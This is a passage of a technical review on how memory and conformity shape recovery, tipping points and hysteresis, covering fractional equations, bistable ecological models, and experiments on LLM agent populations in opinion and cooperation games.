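dx/dt = −a x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ k(t − s) x(s) ds

The first term pulls the displacement back towards zero at rate a. The integral adds up all displacements since the shock, weighted by age. If k is positive, past displacement sustains present displacement, as when agents keep their coins because they have read about others doing so. Appleby and Krol (2010) analyse this equation for positive kernels in *Long Memory in a Linear Stochastic Volterra Differential Equation*. The outcome depends on how fast the kernel fades and on its total weight, W = ∫₀^∞ k(s) ds.

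If W is less than a, the system returns. Take a kernel that fades exponentially, k(s) = c e^(−bs), and call the integral m. Then

dx/dt = −ax + m and dm/dt = cx − bm

With the memory treated as a second variable, m, the future of the pair (x, m) depends only on its current values. If a is 0.2 per round, b is 0.1 and c is 0.01, then W is 0.1, half of a, and the long-run recovery rate is 0.038 per round. This is slower than the behaviour would recover without the record (0.2) or the record would fade without new displacement (0.1), because each sustains the other. The displacement takes about 45 rounds to fall to 5% of its initial size, compared with 15 without memory. Recovery is still exponential in the long run, as it is for any stable linear system with a memory of limited length.

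A kernel that fades as a power of age rules out exponential recovery. If x shrank as e^(−qt), past displacements would grow exponentially with age. This growth would outweigh any power-law decline in k, making the integral too large for the equation to balance. *Error Analysis of Generalized Langevin Equations with Approximated Memory Kernels* (2025) likewise notes that the usual equation for the exponential rate may have no suitable solution for such kernels. According to Appleby and Krol, the displacement at late times is instead its initial value times k(t)/(a − W)². If an event's weight falls as the inverse square of its age, the displacement eventually falls as the inverse square of elapsed time.

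If W equals a, one can rewrite the equation as

dx/dt = ∫₀^∞ k(s) [x(t − s) − x(t)] ds

with x = 0 before the shock. The system now only follows its own past, with no separate pull towards the old level. This may sound like an unlikely coincidence, but agents that purely imitate what they read would behave this way. Let M be ∫₀^∞ s k(s) ds, which is larger when the weight lies further back. If M is finite, the displacement never disappears and settles at 1/(1 + M) of its initial value. In the example, raising c to 0.02 makes W equal to a and M equal to 2, so a third of the displacement remains. A group that the shock pushed from 90% cooperation to 40% would settle at about 73%.

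If M is infinite, as with a kernel that fades as s^(−1−α) with α between 0 and 1, the system does return, and its displacement falls as t^(−(1−α)). A kernel that fades more slowly gives a faster return, because the system gives more weight to the normal period before the shock. If W is greater than a, past displacement pushes harder than the system pulls back, and the displacement grows exponentially.

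### Recovery at a rate of zero

Fractional relaxation is a much-studied case of power-law recovery. It replaces the ordinary derivative with a weighted sum of all past rates of change. For an order α between 0 and 1, the Caputo derivative is

D^α x(t) = (1/Γ(1 − α)) ∫₀ᵗ x′(s) / (t − s)^α ds

where the gamma function Γ only sets the scale. As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary derivative, and D^α x = −x becomes the exponential law with a recovery rate of 1. For smaller α, Mainardi (2013), in *On some properties of the Mittag-Leffler function*, describes a solution that falls very fast at first and later only as t^(−α). For α = 0.5 and an initial displacement of 1, the solution is e^t erfc(√t), where erfc is the complementary error function. *Time-fractional derivatives in relaxation processes* (2008) gives its late-time approximation, 1/√(πt).

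| Time | Exponential | Fractional, order 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.06 |

The fractional system's displacement takes about 1.6 time units to fall to 37% of its initial value and about 126 to fall to 5%, compared with 1 and 3 for the exponential system. It takes about 3,200 units to fall to 1%, compared with 4.6 for the exponential. At time 0.1, however, the fractional system has recovered more than the exponential one. An experimenter who fitted an exponential to the fractional system's displacement at times 0 and 1 would expect it to reach 5% after about 3.5 units rather than 126.

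At late times, the displacement shrinks at a rate of about 1/(2t), so the long-run exponential rate is zero. The system still always returns, so the zero rate does not mark a tipping point as it would in a system without memory. The total elapsed time roughly quadruples with each halving of the displacement.

Mainardi also shows that the same curve is a mixture of exponential recoveries with a continuous range of speeds. The system behaves as if its full state included many hidden variables, some of them extremely slow. A group of agents whose records fade at very different speeds could produce a similar curve over the length of an experiment.

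### Memory in a system with two stable states

Khalighi and colleagues put fractional memory into bistable systems, which have two states that each persist under the same outside conditions. One of their models describes grazed vegetation:

D^α x = r x(1 − x/C) − Bx/(A + x)

Here x is plant biomass, B is grazing pressure, and r, C and A are constants. For suitable values, both bare ground and dense vegetation are stable, with a threshold between them. Khalighi and colleagues also generated 1,000 simpler bistable models with random coefficients. They ran each model without memory (α = 1) and with memory (α = 0.8).

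Memory consistently slowed recovery and made the systems harder to tip. In one grazing example, a recovery index fell from 0.0295 without memory to 0.0031 with it. The index is close to the inverse of the return time, so the return took roughly 320 time units instead of 34. But the system counted as recovered only when its distance from the equilibrium was within 0.01% of the distance between the equilibrium and the threshold, a very strict tolerance for a process with a power-law tail. Khalighi and colleagues mention earlier work in which memory either slowed or sped up recovery, depending on the tolerance.

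They measured resistance to tipping as the smallest temporary rise in grazing that turned vegetation into bare ground. Their figures for the same example imply that grazing could rise from 0.6 by about 0.19 without memory, and by about 0.275 with it, before the vegetation was lost. In another example, where the system returned to equilibrium much more strongly, memory raised the limit by less than half a percent. Memory could also be a drawback when a system started near the threshold, because it kept the system there longer, where a small disturbance could tip it.

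The equation's integral form shows where both effects come from. If F is the right-hand side of the equation, the push on the system at each moment, then

x(t) = x(0) + (1/Γ(α)) ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)^(α−1) F(s) ds

With memory, the effect of each past push fades over time, whereas it would be permanent without memory. The starting state x(0) keeps its full weight. Losses from a burst of grazing therefore partly reverse, which makes the vegetation harder to tip. The effects of pushes back towards equilibrium also fade, so the end of the recovery is slow.

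Memory also allows recoveries that are impossible without it. In one run, grazing rose by 0.275 for ten time units, and the biomass fell below the threshold. A memory-free system would have collapsed, but this one slowly rose back above the threshold and recovered, which Khalighi and colleagues call a rollback. When grazing rose by 0.2755 instead, the biomass again turned back towards the threshold, but then reversed and collapsed, well after grazing had returned to normal. Khalighi and colleagues describe this as a landscape of hills and valleys that keeps moving after the disturbance. Put another way, biomass is only part of the system's full state, so a threshold in biomass alone can't determine whether the system will recover or collapse.

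Memory also widened the gap between collapse and recovery when the simulation slowly worsened conditions and then improved them again. However, α does not change the equilibria, which are the solutions of F = 0, so at least part of this gap may come from slow recovery rather than hysteresis. Changing conditions more slowly would help distinguish the two.

### Counting changes of state

In a noisy system, the state can cross the threshold many times without settling on the other side. Khalighi and colleagues therefore counted only committed transitions. Their system had stable states at −1 and 1. A transition counted only if the state passed 0.9 on its way to 1, or −0.9 on its way to −1, and stayed beyond that value for at least 0.2 time units. Entering the same side again did not count as another transition.

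With identical noise, the system made 23 committed transitions without memory and 15 with memory (α = 0.7). Memory reduced the median stay in one state from 94 to 79 time units but raised the mean from 226 to 350, because a few stays became very long. These figures come from one pair of runs, with 22 and 14 completed stays. In another pair, where the noise was strongest near the threshold, the system switched 59 times with memory and 15 times without it. Memory therefore has no fixed effect on how often a system switches, and the full distribution of stays is more informative than an average switching rate.

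The same rule would help with the twenty agents. If cooperation drops below 50% for one round and recovers in the next, the group has hardly changed its state. An experimenter could count a change only if cooperation stays below 45% for ten rounds, and should choose these numbers before looking at the results.

### Fitting a model without memory

A memory-free model can fit data from a system with memory and still give the wrong tipping point. Khalighi and colleagues generated biomass curves with α = 0.8 at eleven levels of grazing, then fitted the same equation without memory (α = 1). The curves matched well, but the fitted model tipped at a grazing level of about 0.8 instead of the true value of about 1.2. In another test with two temporary drops in grazing, of 1 and 1.5, the fitted model reproduced the biomass but estimated the drops at 0.63 and 1.01.

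This failure occurred partly because the grazing levels were free parameters in the fit. For example, the fit matched the data for a true level of 0.4 by using a level of 0.24. An experimenter who sets the payoffs in a game knows their true values and can hold them fixed, and a memory-free model might then fit visibly worse. The risk of this failure is greater when someone infers the outside conditions from the behaviour itself.

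### Warning signs

Most warning signs of a tipping point rely on slowing recovery. As the recovery rate k falls, the effects of random disturbances last longer and accumulate, so the variance grows and successive measurements become more alike. If the disturbances are independent from moment to moment, the variance is σ²/(2k), where σ is their strength, so it rises tenfold when k falls from 1 to 0.1.

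Kuehn and colleagues show that this rule can fail when disturbances depend on earlier ones. In one case, later disturbances tend to undo earlier ones over a time τ, and the variance is σ²/(2(k + 1/τ)). With τ = 1, the variance rises only from 0.25σ² to 0.45σ² as k falls from 1 to 0.1, and reaches 0.5σ² at the tipping point. In another case, disturbances tend to continue in the same direction for a long time. The variance then grows as k^(−2H), where the Hurst index H, between 0.5 and 1, measures this persistence. At H = 0.9, the same fall in k raises the variance about 63-fold. An observer who assumes independent disturbances could therefore miss a tipping point or misjudge its distance. They could also mistake an approaching sudden collapse for a transition that can be gradual, because persistent noise can make the variance grow in the same way before both.

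Warning signs also depend on whether the system starts to oscillate when it loses stability. *Impact of spinning on the early-warning signs in non-Markovian stochastic systems* (Bernuzzi, Blessing Neamţu and Rudik, 2026) finds that before a transition to oscillations, the variance grows in inverse proportion to the distance to the threshold for every type of noise it studies. Rotation mixes fluctuations from different phases of the cycle, which weakens the influence of the noise's memory. For other transitions, the paper shows that the spectrum, which describes how the variance is spread over slow and fast fluctuations, can give a warning even when the total variance does not. Grassi's agents with a shared record lose their stability through oscillations, so the variance of their disagreement may be a fairly robust warning sign.

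Memory in the system's own response causes a different problem. In Khalighi and colleagues' simulations, the system stayed within one stable state and was not near a tipping point. Memory raised the variance of the raw data and made successive measurements less alike, but once the data were averaged over longer blocks, it lowered their variance and made them more persistent. If a designer gives agents a longer memory halfway through an experiment, these indicators may therefore change even though the group is no closer to collapse.

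### What depends on the fractional form

The full-state argument holds for any memory that one can list in full, and Appleby and Krol's results cover a broad class of kernels. But the numbers for order 0.5 and the rollbacks in the grazing model come from the fractional equation. Khalighi and colleagues tested only this form of memory, in systems with one variable, and say that other kernels may behave differently. No one has shown that the fractional equation describes language-model agents.

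The fractional model's result may not carry over to language-model agents. In that model, the system is harder to tip because the effects of past pushes fade while the starting state keeps its full weight. An agent with a 20-round window eventually loses all record of its starting state. A permanent note about a disruption doesn't fade, and it may make the next collapse easier. A power-law recovery curve would not show that an agent follows the fractional model. The toy agent with a full history and feedback of 0.5 had a displacement that fell as 1/√n, the same power as fractional relaxation of order 0.5, but only because its history kept getting longer.

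Estimating the weights of past events is safer than assuming their form. *EcoMem* (Itter, Vanhatalo and Finley, 2019) does this for ecosystems by fitting a smooth curve of weights that add up to one. At 34 sites in Alberta, aspen growth still reflected caterpillar damage from up to eight years earlier. A model without memory gave a much weaker estimate of the damage. The user must choose the longest possible lag in advance, and the method works poorly when the disturbance changes slowly, because neighbouring lags then look almost the same. For the twenty agents, many short disruptions at irregular intervals would therefore reveal more about the weights than one long disruption.

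## Can a population remember a shock that none of its members remembers?

In the designs described so far, a shock had lasting effects because a window, a note or a log kept some record of it. A group can also stay changed when its agents keep no record. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with agents that see only the others' current opinions.

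Each experiment had fifty agents running on the same language model, and each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At every step, the software picked one agent at random, showed the model a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' current opinions, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The prompt didn't include any arguments, any history, or the agent's own current opinion. The software also gave the agents new random names at every step. Fifty steps make one sweep, in which each agent gets one turn on average.

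The full state of such a group is its list of current opinions, and because the names keep changing, only the number of supporters on each side matters. Let m be the share supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so m is 1 if all support A, 0 at an even split and −1 if all support B. Any displacement therefore shows up in m, whereas with notes it could go unobserved.

The starting point could decide the outcome. When Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved towards "gender self-identification". When 70% started with "biological sex classification", some runs ended near one extreme and some near the other. When 90% did, almost all runs stayed with it. The same model always returned to "renewable energy", however large the starting majority for "fossil fuels". Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller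 model, always returned to "gender self-identification". Whether a starting majority persists therefore depends on both the model and the question.

### Conformity and bias

De Marzo and colleagues measured the probability P(m) that an agent chooses A when the group stands at m. For nearly all combinations of nine models and 100 opinion pairs, one formula fitted well:

P(m) = ½ (tanh[b(m + h)] + 1)

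The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The conformity b (unrelated to the feedback b of the toy agent) sets how steeply the choice depends on the majority. At b = 0, the agent chooses at random, with equal probability for A and B. The bias h is the model's own preference for A, and an agent is equally likely to choose A or B when m = −h. With h = 0.2, for example, this happens when 60% of the group supports B.

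Counting A as 1 and B as −1, the average new opinion is 2P − 1, or tanh[b(m + h)]. It replaces the opinion of a randomly chosen agent, which is m on average. Each step therefore moves m by 1/N of the difference, where N is the number of agents, and with time measured in sweeps

dm/dt = tanh[b(m + h)] − m

The group is in equilibrium when m = tanh[b(m + h)]. This is the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom responds to the average direction of all the others.

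To see when there are two stable states, compare the S-curve with the straight line m. If b is at most 1, the curve is never steeper than the line, so the two cross only once. If b is above 1 and the bias is weak, they cross three times, giving a stable state on each side and an unstable one in between, which is the threshold. A stronger bias shifts the curve sideways until the disfavoured state and the threshold meet and disappear. At that point the curve just touches the line, so its slope, b(1 − m²), equals 1, and the size of m is √(1 − 1/b). Putting this into the equilibrium equation gives the largest bias at which both states exist:

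h_c = √(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) artanh √(1 − 1/b)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group is bistable if b is above 1 and the size of h is below h_c. The limit is 0.14 at b = 1.5, 0.27 at b = 2 and 0.43 at b = 3, and it approaches 1 for very strong conformity. A more conformist group can thus hold on to an opinion that its members dislike more.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the bistable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The paper gives no percentages for the other six models, but reports that smaller ones such as Llama 3.1 8B had weaker conformity and fewer bistable pairs. To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavours, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The groups kept the disfavoured opinion for pairs inside the boundary and abandoned it for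 pairs outside. (Just outside, a group can linger for some time before it returns.)

The formula also held at three randomness settings, with five versions of the prompt, and for groups of 20 to 500 agents. But the fitted b and h differed enough between prompts to move some pairs across the boundary. Rewording the question may therefore change whether a shock has a lasting effect.

### Adding and removing stubborn agents

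Starting a group in an unusual state is not quite the same as shocking it, so De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary agents and later removed them. For the gender pair, they added 35 stubborn agents supporting the disfavoured opinion. The ordinary agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the stubborn ones had gone. For renewable against non-renewable energy, they added 225 stubborn agents, and the group returned to its original opinion after their removal. The results differed because the gender pair is bistable and the energy pair isn't. The size of the shock can't explain the difference, since the group recovered from a shock more than six times as large as the one that had a lasting effect.

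They then changed the number of stubborn agents gradually. Let z be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, with a minus sign if the stubborn agents support B. They started at z = −0.6, with 30 stubborn supporters of B, raised z to 0.6, and then lowered it back. At each new value, the group started from its final state at the previous one. They let the group settle for 100 steps at the first value and 50 at each later one, then averaged m over 25 more steps. For the gender pair with Gemma 3 27B, the upward and downward paths formed a loop in all three repetitions. With no stubborn agents present, the group supported B on the way up and A on the way down.

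A step in this paper normally means one agent's turn, so 50 settling steps give each of the 50 agents an average of one turn. Because agents are picked at random, about 18 of them get no turn in that time. Some of the loop's width may come from the group lagging behind the changes, and repeating the sweep at other speeds would test this. The injection experiment is better evidence of bistability because the ordinary agents did not return even after the stubborn ones were gone.

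The formula also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group. They dilute the influence of the ordinary agents and shift what everyone sees, so the equilibrium becomes

m = tanh[b((m + z)/(1 + |z|) + h)]

where |z| is the size of z regardless of its sign. For b = 1.5 and h = 0, the original majority stops being stable when the stubborn agents on the other side reach |z| = 0.098, or about five for every 50 ordinary agents. Removing all five doesn't bring the majority back, but adding five on the original side does. Across the models, the observed tipping points followed such predictions closely on average, and De Marzo and colleagues report some pairs for which fewer than 10% were enough.

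Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found a similar effect in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They placed 30 agents on a network, gave them a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and raised the share of permanent believers before lowering it to zero. Once the group had reached consensus, everyone kept believing the claim even after that share fell to zero. The loop was larger for less plausible claims, with an area of 0.067 for a plausible claim and 0.252 for an implausible one. For a second model, the areas were zero and 0.248. But the prompt told these agents whether they already held the belief, and believers rarely gave it up. Part of the persistence may therefore come from each agent sticking to its own belief, which De Marzo's agents could not do because they didn't know what theirs was.

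Stubborn minorities do not always win over a group. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn moved the final average opinion by at most 0.15. The stubborn agents mostly prevented agreement, and for one small model the share of runs ending in consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. This result doesn't contradict the conformity model, because 10% is too few to tip a group for many values of b and h. But in the same paper, each model's own drift and the wording of the prompt mattered more than the network, so a threshold measured for one model and prompt may be wrong for another.

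### Quick recovery from small shocks, none from large ones

Two examples with no bias show how little the recovery from small shocks can reveal about large ones.

At b = 0.95, the only equilibrium is an even split. Close to it, tanh(bm) is nearly bm, so dm/dt is about −0.05m. A small displacement takes 20 sweeps to shrink to 37% of its initial size, but the group eventually reverses every shock, including one that makes all agents agree. On average, m falls from 1 to 0.37 in about 7 sweeps and to 0.1 in about 28. (With only 50 agents, m varies by about 0.35 around zero anyway, so one would see this recovery clearly only by averaging many runs.)

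At b = 1.5, the stable states are m = 0.86 and m = −0.86, which are majorities of about 93% for A and B respectively. The recovery rate near either state is 1 − b(1 − m²), or 0.61 per sweep, so a small displacement shrinks to 37% of its size in about 1.7 sweeps. But if a shock leaves even a modest majority on the other side, the group will most likely complete the switch and stay there.

A large shock can therefore permanently change the group that recovers twelve times faster from small shocks. Slow recovery at b = 0.95 correctly indicates a nearby threshold at b = 1, but the group is below that threshold, where it always recovers.

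Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, proved the general result for this update rule without bias. When b is below 1, a large group loses all trace of its starting state after about ln N/(2(1 − b)) sweeps, which would be 39 sweeps for 50 agents at b = 0.95. When b is above 1, this time grows at least exponentially with N. A group confined to one side of the even split still settles in a time that grows only as ln N, so almost all of the longer time is spent waiting for the group to change sides.

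At b = 1, the linear term disappears and dm/dt is about −m³/3. The displacement of a large group then falls as 1/√t, the same power as in fractional relaxation of order 0.5. So a power-law recovery doesn't show that the individual agents have memory.

Chance matters most for shocks that end near the threshold. Suppose a shock at b = 1.5 reduces the original majority from 93% to 55%. The equation for the average predicts that this majority will grow back. But in a group of 50, the random choices of the next few agents can outweigh the small lead, and a rough calculation gives about a 31% chance that the group switches sides. With 1,000 agents, the chance is about 1%. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of size when populations settled on one of two words. Above some size, a population that could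 reach consensus always chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. One shocked run of a small group therefore can't show which side of the threshold the shock left it on.

### How long a flipped majority lasts

A finite group can eventually return from the flipped state. At b = 1.5 with 93% supporting B, each agent has a 7% chance of choosing A when its turn comes. In a group of 50, usually three or four agents do so, and they soon switch back. Very rarely, enough agents choose A in quick succession to reach an even split, and the group may then complete the return to A. The equation for dm/dt never shows a return because it describes an infinitely large group, in which these chance runs average out completely.

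*On uniform in time propagation of chaos in metastable cases* (Journel and Le Bris, 2025) analyses this for a close variant of the model. A finite group is certain to leave its side eventually, but the average wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. Until then, the group follows the infinite-group equation closely and fluctuates steadily around the flipped state. The flipped state is called metastable because it looks like an equilibrium but has a finite lifetime.

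*Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures* (Bianchi and Gaudillière, 2011) gives a formula for the average lifetime in large groups. At b = 1.5 without bias, the average lifetime is about 11.4 e^(0.115N) sweeps. The exponent measures how much less likely an even split is than the usual majority. The table also includes a group with a small bias towards the original opinion and one with stronger conformity.

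| Agents | b = 1.5, no bias | b = 1.5, bias 0.05 | b = 2, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 sweeps | 40 | 4,700 |
| 50 | 3,600 | 230 | 85 million |
| 100 | 1.1 million | 4,200 | about 10¹⁵ |

The figures for 20 agents are rough, because the formula becomes exact only as groups grow. With 100 agents, no bias and b = 1.5, each reversal would take about 110 million model calls, so an ordinary experiment won't produce one. With 20 agents, several reversals might well occur in a run of a few hundred sweeps. A bias of 0.05 also matters a lot, even though it is well inside the boundary of 0.14.

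The waiting time before a group returns is nearly exponentially distributed, so a group of 50 with no bias has about a 3% chance of returning in the next 100 sweeps, whether it flipped ten sweeps ago or a thousand. Its majority does not weaken in the meantime, so the return cannot be predicted from the curve of a single run. The average over many such groups, however, declines smoothly to 37% in about 1,800 sweeps. Although no group recovers slowly, an experimenter who saw only the average might report a very slow recovery.

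For real agents, these lifetimes depend on the fitted formula holding even for rare choices. At b = 3, the formula predicts that an agent facing unanimous opposition will dissent about once in 400 turns. If the model never dissents, a unanimous group can never return. Checking whether it does would take many hundreds of calls with a unanimous list, and a fit that looks good over the whole range of m is little evidence either way.

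The lifetimes also rise this fast only if conformity stays constant as the group grows. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's earlier study of memoryless agents without bias, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), found that conformity declined in large enough groups for most models. If conformity falls below 1, the group no longer has two stable states and will lose its majority without any shock. Their 2026 paper tested three models at several group sizes and found that conformity was stable or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while bias tended to shrink.

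*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) traced the decline to the difficulty of reading a long list. GPT-4o's conformity fell with group size when it had to read everyone's opinion, but not when the prompt also gave the totals. Itkin estimated that conformity would fall to 1 at between 900 and 1,600 agents for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. The newer Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified even weak majorities without error at every group size tested. Adding a line with the totals to the prompt could therefore let a very large group keep a majority it would otherwise lose, and with it the effect of a shock.

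### Two options, full visibility and no history

De Marzo's agents had to choose one of two opinions, could see everyone's choice, and remembered nothing. Their written reasoning was also switched off or set to a minimum. None of these experiments involved payoffs, whereas agents in the shared-pot game would gain or lose coins and might notice that cooperating earns more. If the payoffs acted as a strong enough bias, they would remove the second stable state. This possibility should be tested.

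Adding a third option does not necessarily change the basic mechanism. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) derives similar equations for debating agents with three or more choices, and for groups that mix several models. But an agent that can abstain could leave a majority without joining the other side. De Marzo's software did not allow this. When a reply matched neither option, the software kept the agent's old opinion.

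Agents do not all have to see each other. Bovier, Marello and Pulvirenti (2019), in *Metastability for the dilute Curie-Weiss model with Glauber dynamics*, studied a group in which only a random share of all pairs interact. They proved that, with a small bias, the average lifetime of the disfavoured state is likely to be close to its value in the fully connected model. Each agent in a large group still has very many neighbours in their model. The equation for m becomes less accurate when agents see only a handful of others. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* gives an error roughly proportional to one over the average number of neighbours.

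The pattern of links can then matter too. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks with the same number of links per agent. In networks where an agent's neighbours were mostly also each other's neighbours, a belief spread to 67% of the group on average, compared with 43% in nearly random networks. Agents adopted the claim only after several of their neighbours believed it, which happens more easily in tight clusters. A shock concentrated in one cluster might similarly survive there after the rest of the group has recovered, and the overall m would then no longer fully describe the group's state.

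The experiment is a clear demonstration because its agents have no individual memory, but most deployed agents do. Itkin gave DeepSeek agents a controlled history of past interactions and measured how much each interaction moved their attitude. The past interactions together had 47% as much weight as the current one. Almost all of this weight came from the last few interactions, so the memory kernel is short and has no long power-law tail. P(m) alone would therefore not predict such an agent's next choice.

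### Simple models of social hysteresis

Researchers have long used models like this one to explain why people's habits outlast the conditions that produced them. *Toward Understanding of the Social Hysteresis* reviews examples such as political polarization and employees' delayed response to wage incentives, and describes hysteresis as a form of collective memory. It distinguishes hysteresis caused by outside influences, such as laws and media campaigns, from hysteresis caused by random changes in people's own decisions. The stubborn agents are an outside influence.

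A model of how groups agree on names gives a similar critical share for a committed minority. In the binary agreement model, which *Network resilience* (2020) reviews, pairs of agents talk and may adopt each other's opinion, A or B, while committed agents never change. Below a committed share of about 9.6%, the old majority remains stable. Above it, that stable state has merged with the threshold and disappeared, and the committed agents convert everyone else. The conformity model gives a similar figure, 8.9% of all agents, at b = 1.5 without bias. But in the naming model, an uncommitted agent can also hold both opinions for a while, and it never introduces an opinion that nobody around it expresses. If everyone has switched to A and the committed agents then leave, no one is left to bring up B, so the group can never return to it. The conformity model does allow a return, because its agents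 sometimes choose the minority opinion at random.

According to Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, model estimates of the critical share range from 10% to 40% of the population, and controlled experiments with people support 25%. Their agents remembered past plays, unlike De Marzo's. Even within the conformity model, the share depends on b and h, so none of these values is universal.

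In the q-voter model, an agent looks at q others and follows them if they all agree, but sometimes it ignores them or does the opposite. *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (2026) studies a version in which agents have both a private and an expressed opinion. It finds that as randomness increases, agreement disappears gradually if q is 2 but suddenly if q is 4. When q is 4, there is also a range of randomness in which either agreement or division can persist.

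In the conformity model without bias, a temporary burst of randomness can lower b below 1 and destroy the majority. When b returns to 1.5, a majority always forms again, though possibly on the other side. In the q-voter model with q = 4, the group may stay divided after the burst ends. An experimenter could test which model better describes language-model agents by making their choices random for a few sweeps and then checking whether any majority returns.

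Fixed differences between agents can also create or remove hysteresis. *When heterogeneity drives hysteresis* (2025) studies a q-voter model in which some agents oppose the group they see. With more than two opinions, the model has hysteresis if the same agents are always the contrarians, but not if every agent is a contrarian now and then. With two opinions, it has none either way. When agents act independently instead of opposing the group, fixed roles have the opposite effect and, with two opinions, remove the sudden transition. De Marzo's fifty agents were copies of one model with the same prompt, so those experiments can't show how a group with different models or permanent roles would respond.

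## Does a longer memory change the equilibrium itself?

In the toy comparison of memory designs, the agent returned to zero displacement with both the sliding window and the full history, so the two return times could be compared. If an agent does something other than average what it remembers, a longer memory can change where it settles.

Suppose an agent cooperates only if its partner has not defected in the last n rounds, and the partner defects by accident in 2% of rounds. The agent then cooperates in 0.98ⁿ of rounds, which is 96% for n = 2, 67% for n = 20 and 20% for n = 80. After a burst of defections, the rate is zero for every n until the burst has left the window. But an experimenter who counts any rate within 20 percentage points of the usual one as normal would record no disturbance for n = 80, even though the burst stays in the window for 80 rounds. If the partner follows the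 same rule, the two agents can also get stuck defecting, because each keeps adding defections to the other's window.

### Seven models in four games

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven models and nine history lengths between 0 and 80 rounds, with three runs per condition. The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and they reasoned in writing before each move. Two of the four games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, are two-player choices between cooperating and defecting. The Public Goods Game is a three-player version of the shared pot. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation.

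Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. It stayed at 95% or more in the other 10, except for a dip to 90% at ten rounds for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game. These counts ignore the shortest histories. The declines varied a lot in size. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the Trust Game fell only from 38% to 35% between 2 and 80 rounds, while cooperation fell by an average of about 27 points across all 28 combinations.

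| Cooperation (%) by rounds of history | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3 | 83 | 93 | 99 | 58 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Public Goods | 4 | 90 | 83 | 71 | 63 | 65 | 46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

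GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 92.1% with 2 rounds of history to 20.6% with 80. Most of this drop came between 3 rounds (84.9%) and 5 (36.2%), so even a small change to the window can matter. With no history, cooperation was usually low because the agents couldn't respond to each other. Adding memory therefore raises cooperation at first, but in many settings adding more then lowers it.

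These rates are averages over whole runs, so they include the time before the agents settled. Liu and colleagues report both a plain average payoff and one that discounts each later round by 1%, which gives the first 100 of 500 rounds about 64% of the weight instead of 20%. For GPT-OSS-120B in the Trust Game with 80 rounds of history, the plain average was 4.75 points and the discounted one 6.00. As a rough estimate, if the payoff level changed only once, after round 100, it was about 7.0 before and 4.2 after. Mutual cooperation earns 10 points and mutual defection earns 4, so these agents probably cooperated a fair amount at first and then settled near complete defection.

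### Runs that settle in different places

Longer histories often made runs of the same setting less alike. As the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, the standard deviation across the three runs rose from 1.8 to 15.1 points for GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and from 0.2 to 24.0 for Llama-4-Scout in the Public Goods Game. With 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% in the Traveler's Dilemma, with a standard deviation of 46.6. One run near 100% and two near 1% would give these figures, so probably none of the runs was close to the average.

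Liu and colleagues saw such a split directly after they retrained Mistral-7B on written reasoning that looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma rose from 16.6% to 95.9%. At some shorter lengths, however, one or two of eight runs collapsed into mutual undercutting while the others cooperated. (About 98% of such forward-looking reasoning ended in a cooperative move, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate.)

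Three runs that end similarly don't prove that only one outcome is possible. For GPT-OSS-20B in the Public Goods Game with 80 rounds of history, the paper reports 5.2% (standard deviation 0.4) in its main results but 21.2% (standard deviation 22.3) for the same setting in its comparison with mixed groups. An experimenter who shocks one run and sees it end at 5% therefore needs to know how often undisturbed runs end there too.

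### Mixed memories, replaced histories and written reasoning

The equilibrium can depend on the mixture of memory lengths in a group. In the Trust Game, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw 2 rounds with one that saw 80. With Llama-4-Scout, the short-memory agent cooperated 32.3% of the time and the long-memory agent 4.2%. Their joint rate was 18.2%, compared with 45.2% for two short-memory agents and 2.0% for two long-memory agents. In all five models tested, the long-memory agent cooperated less than its short-memory partner.

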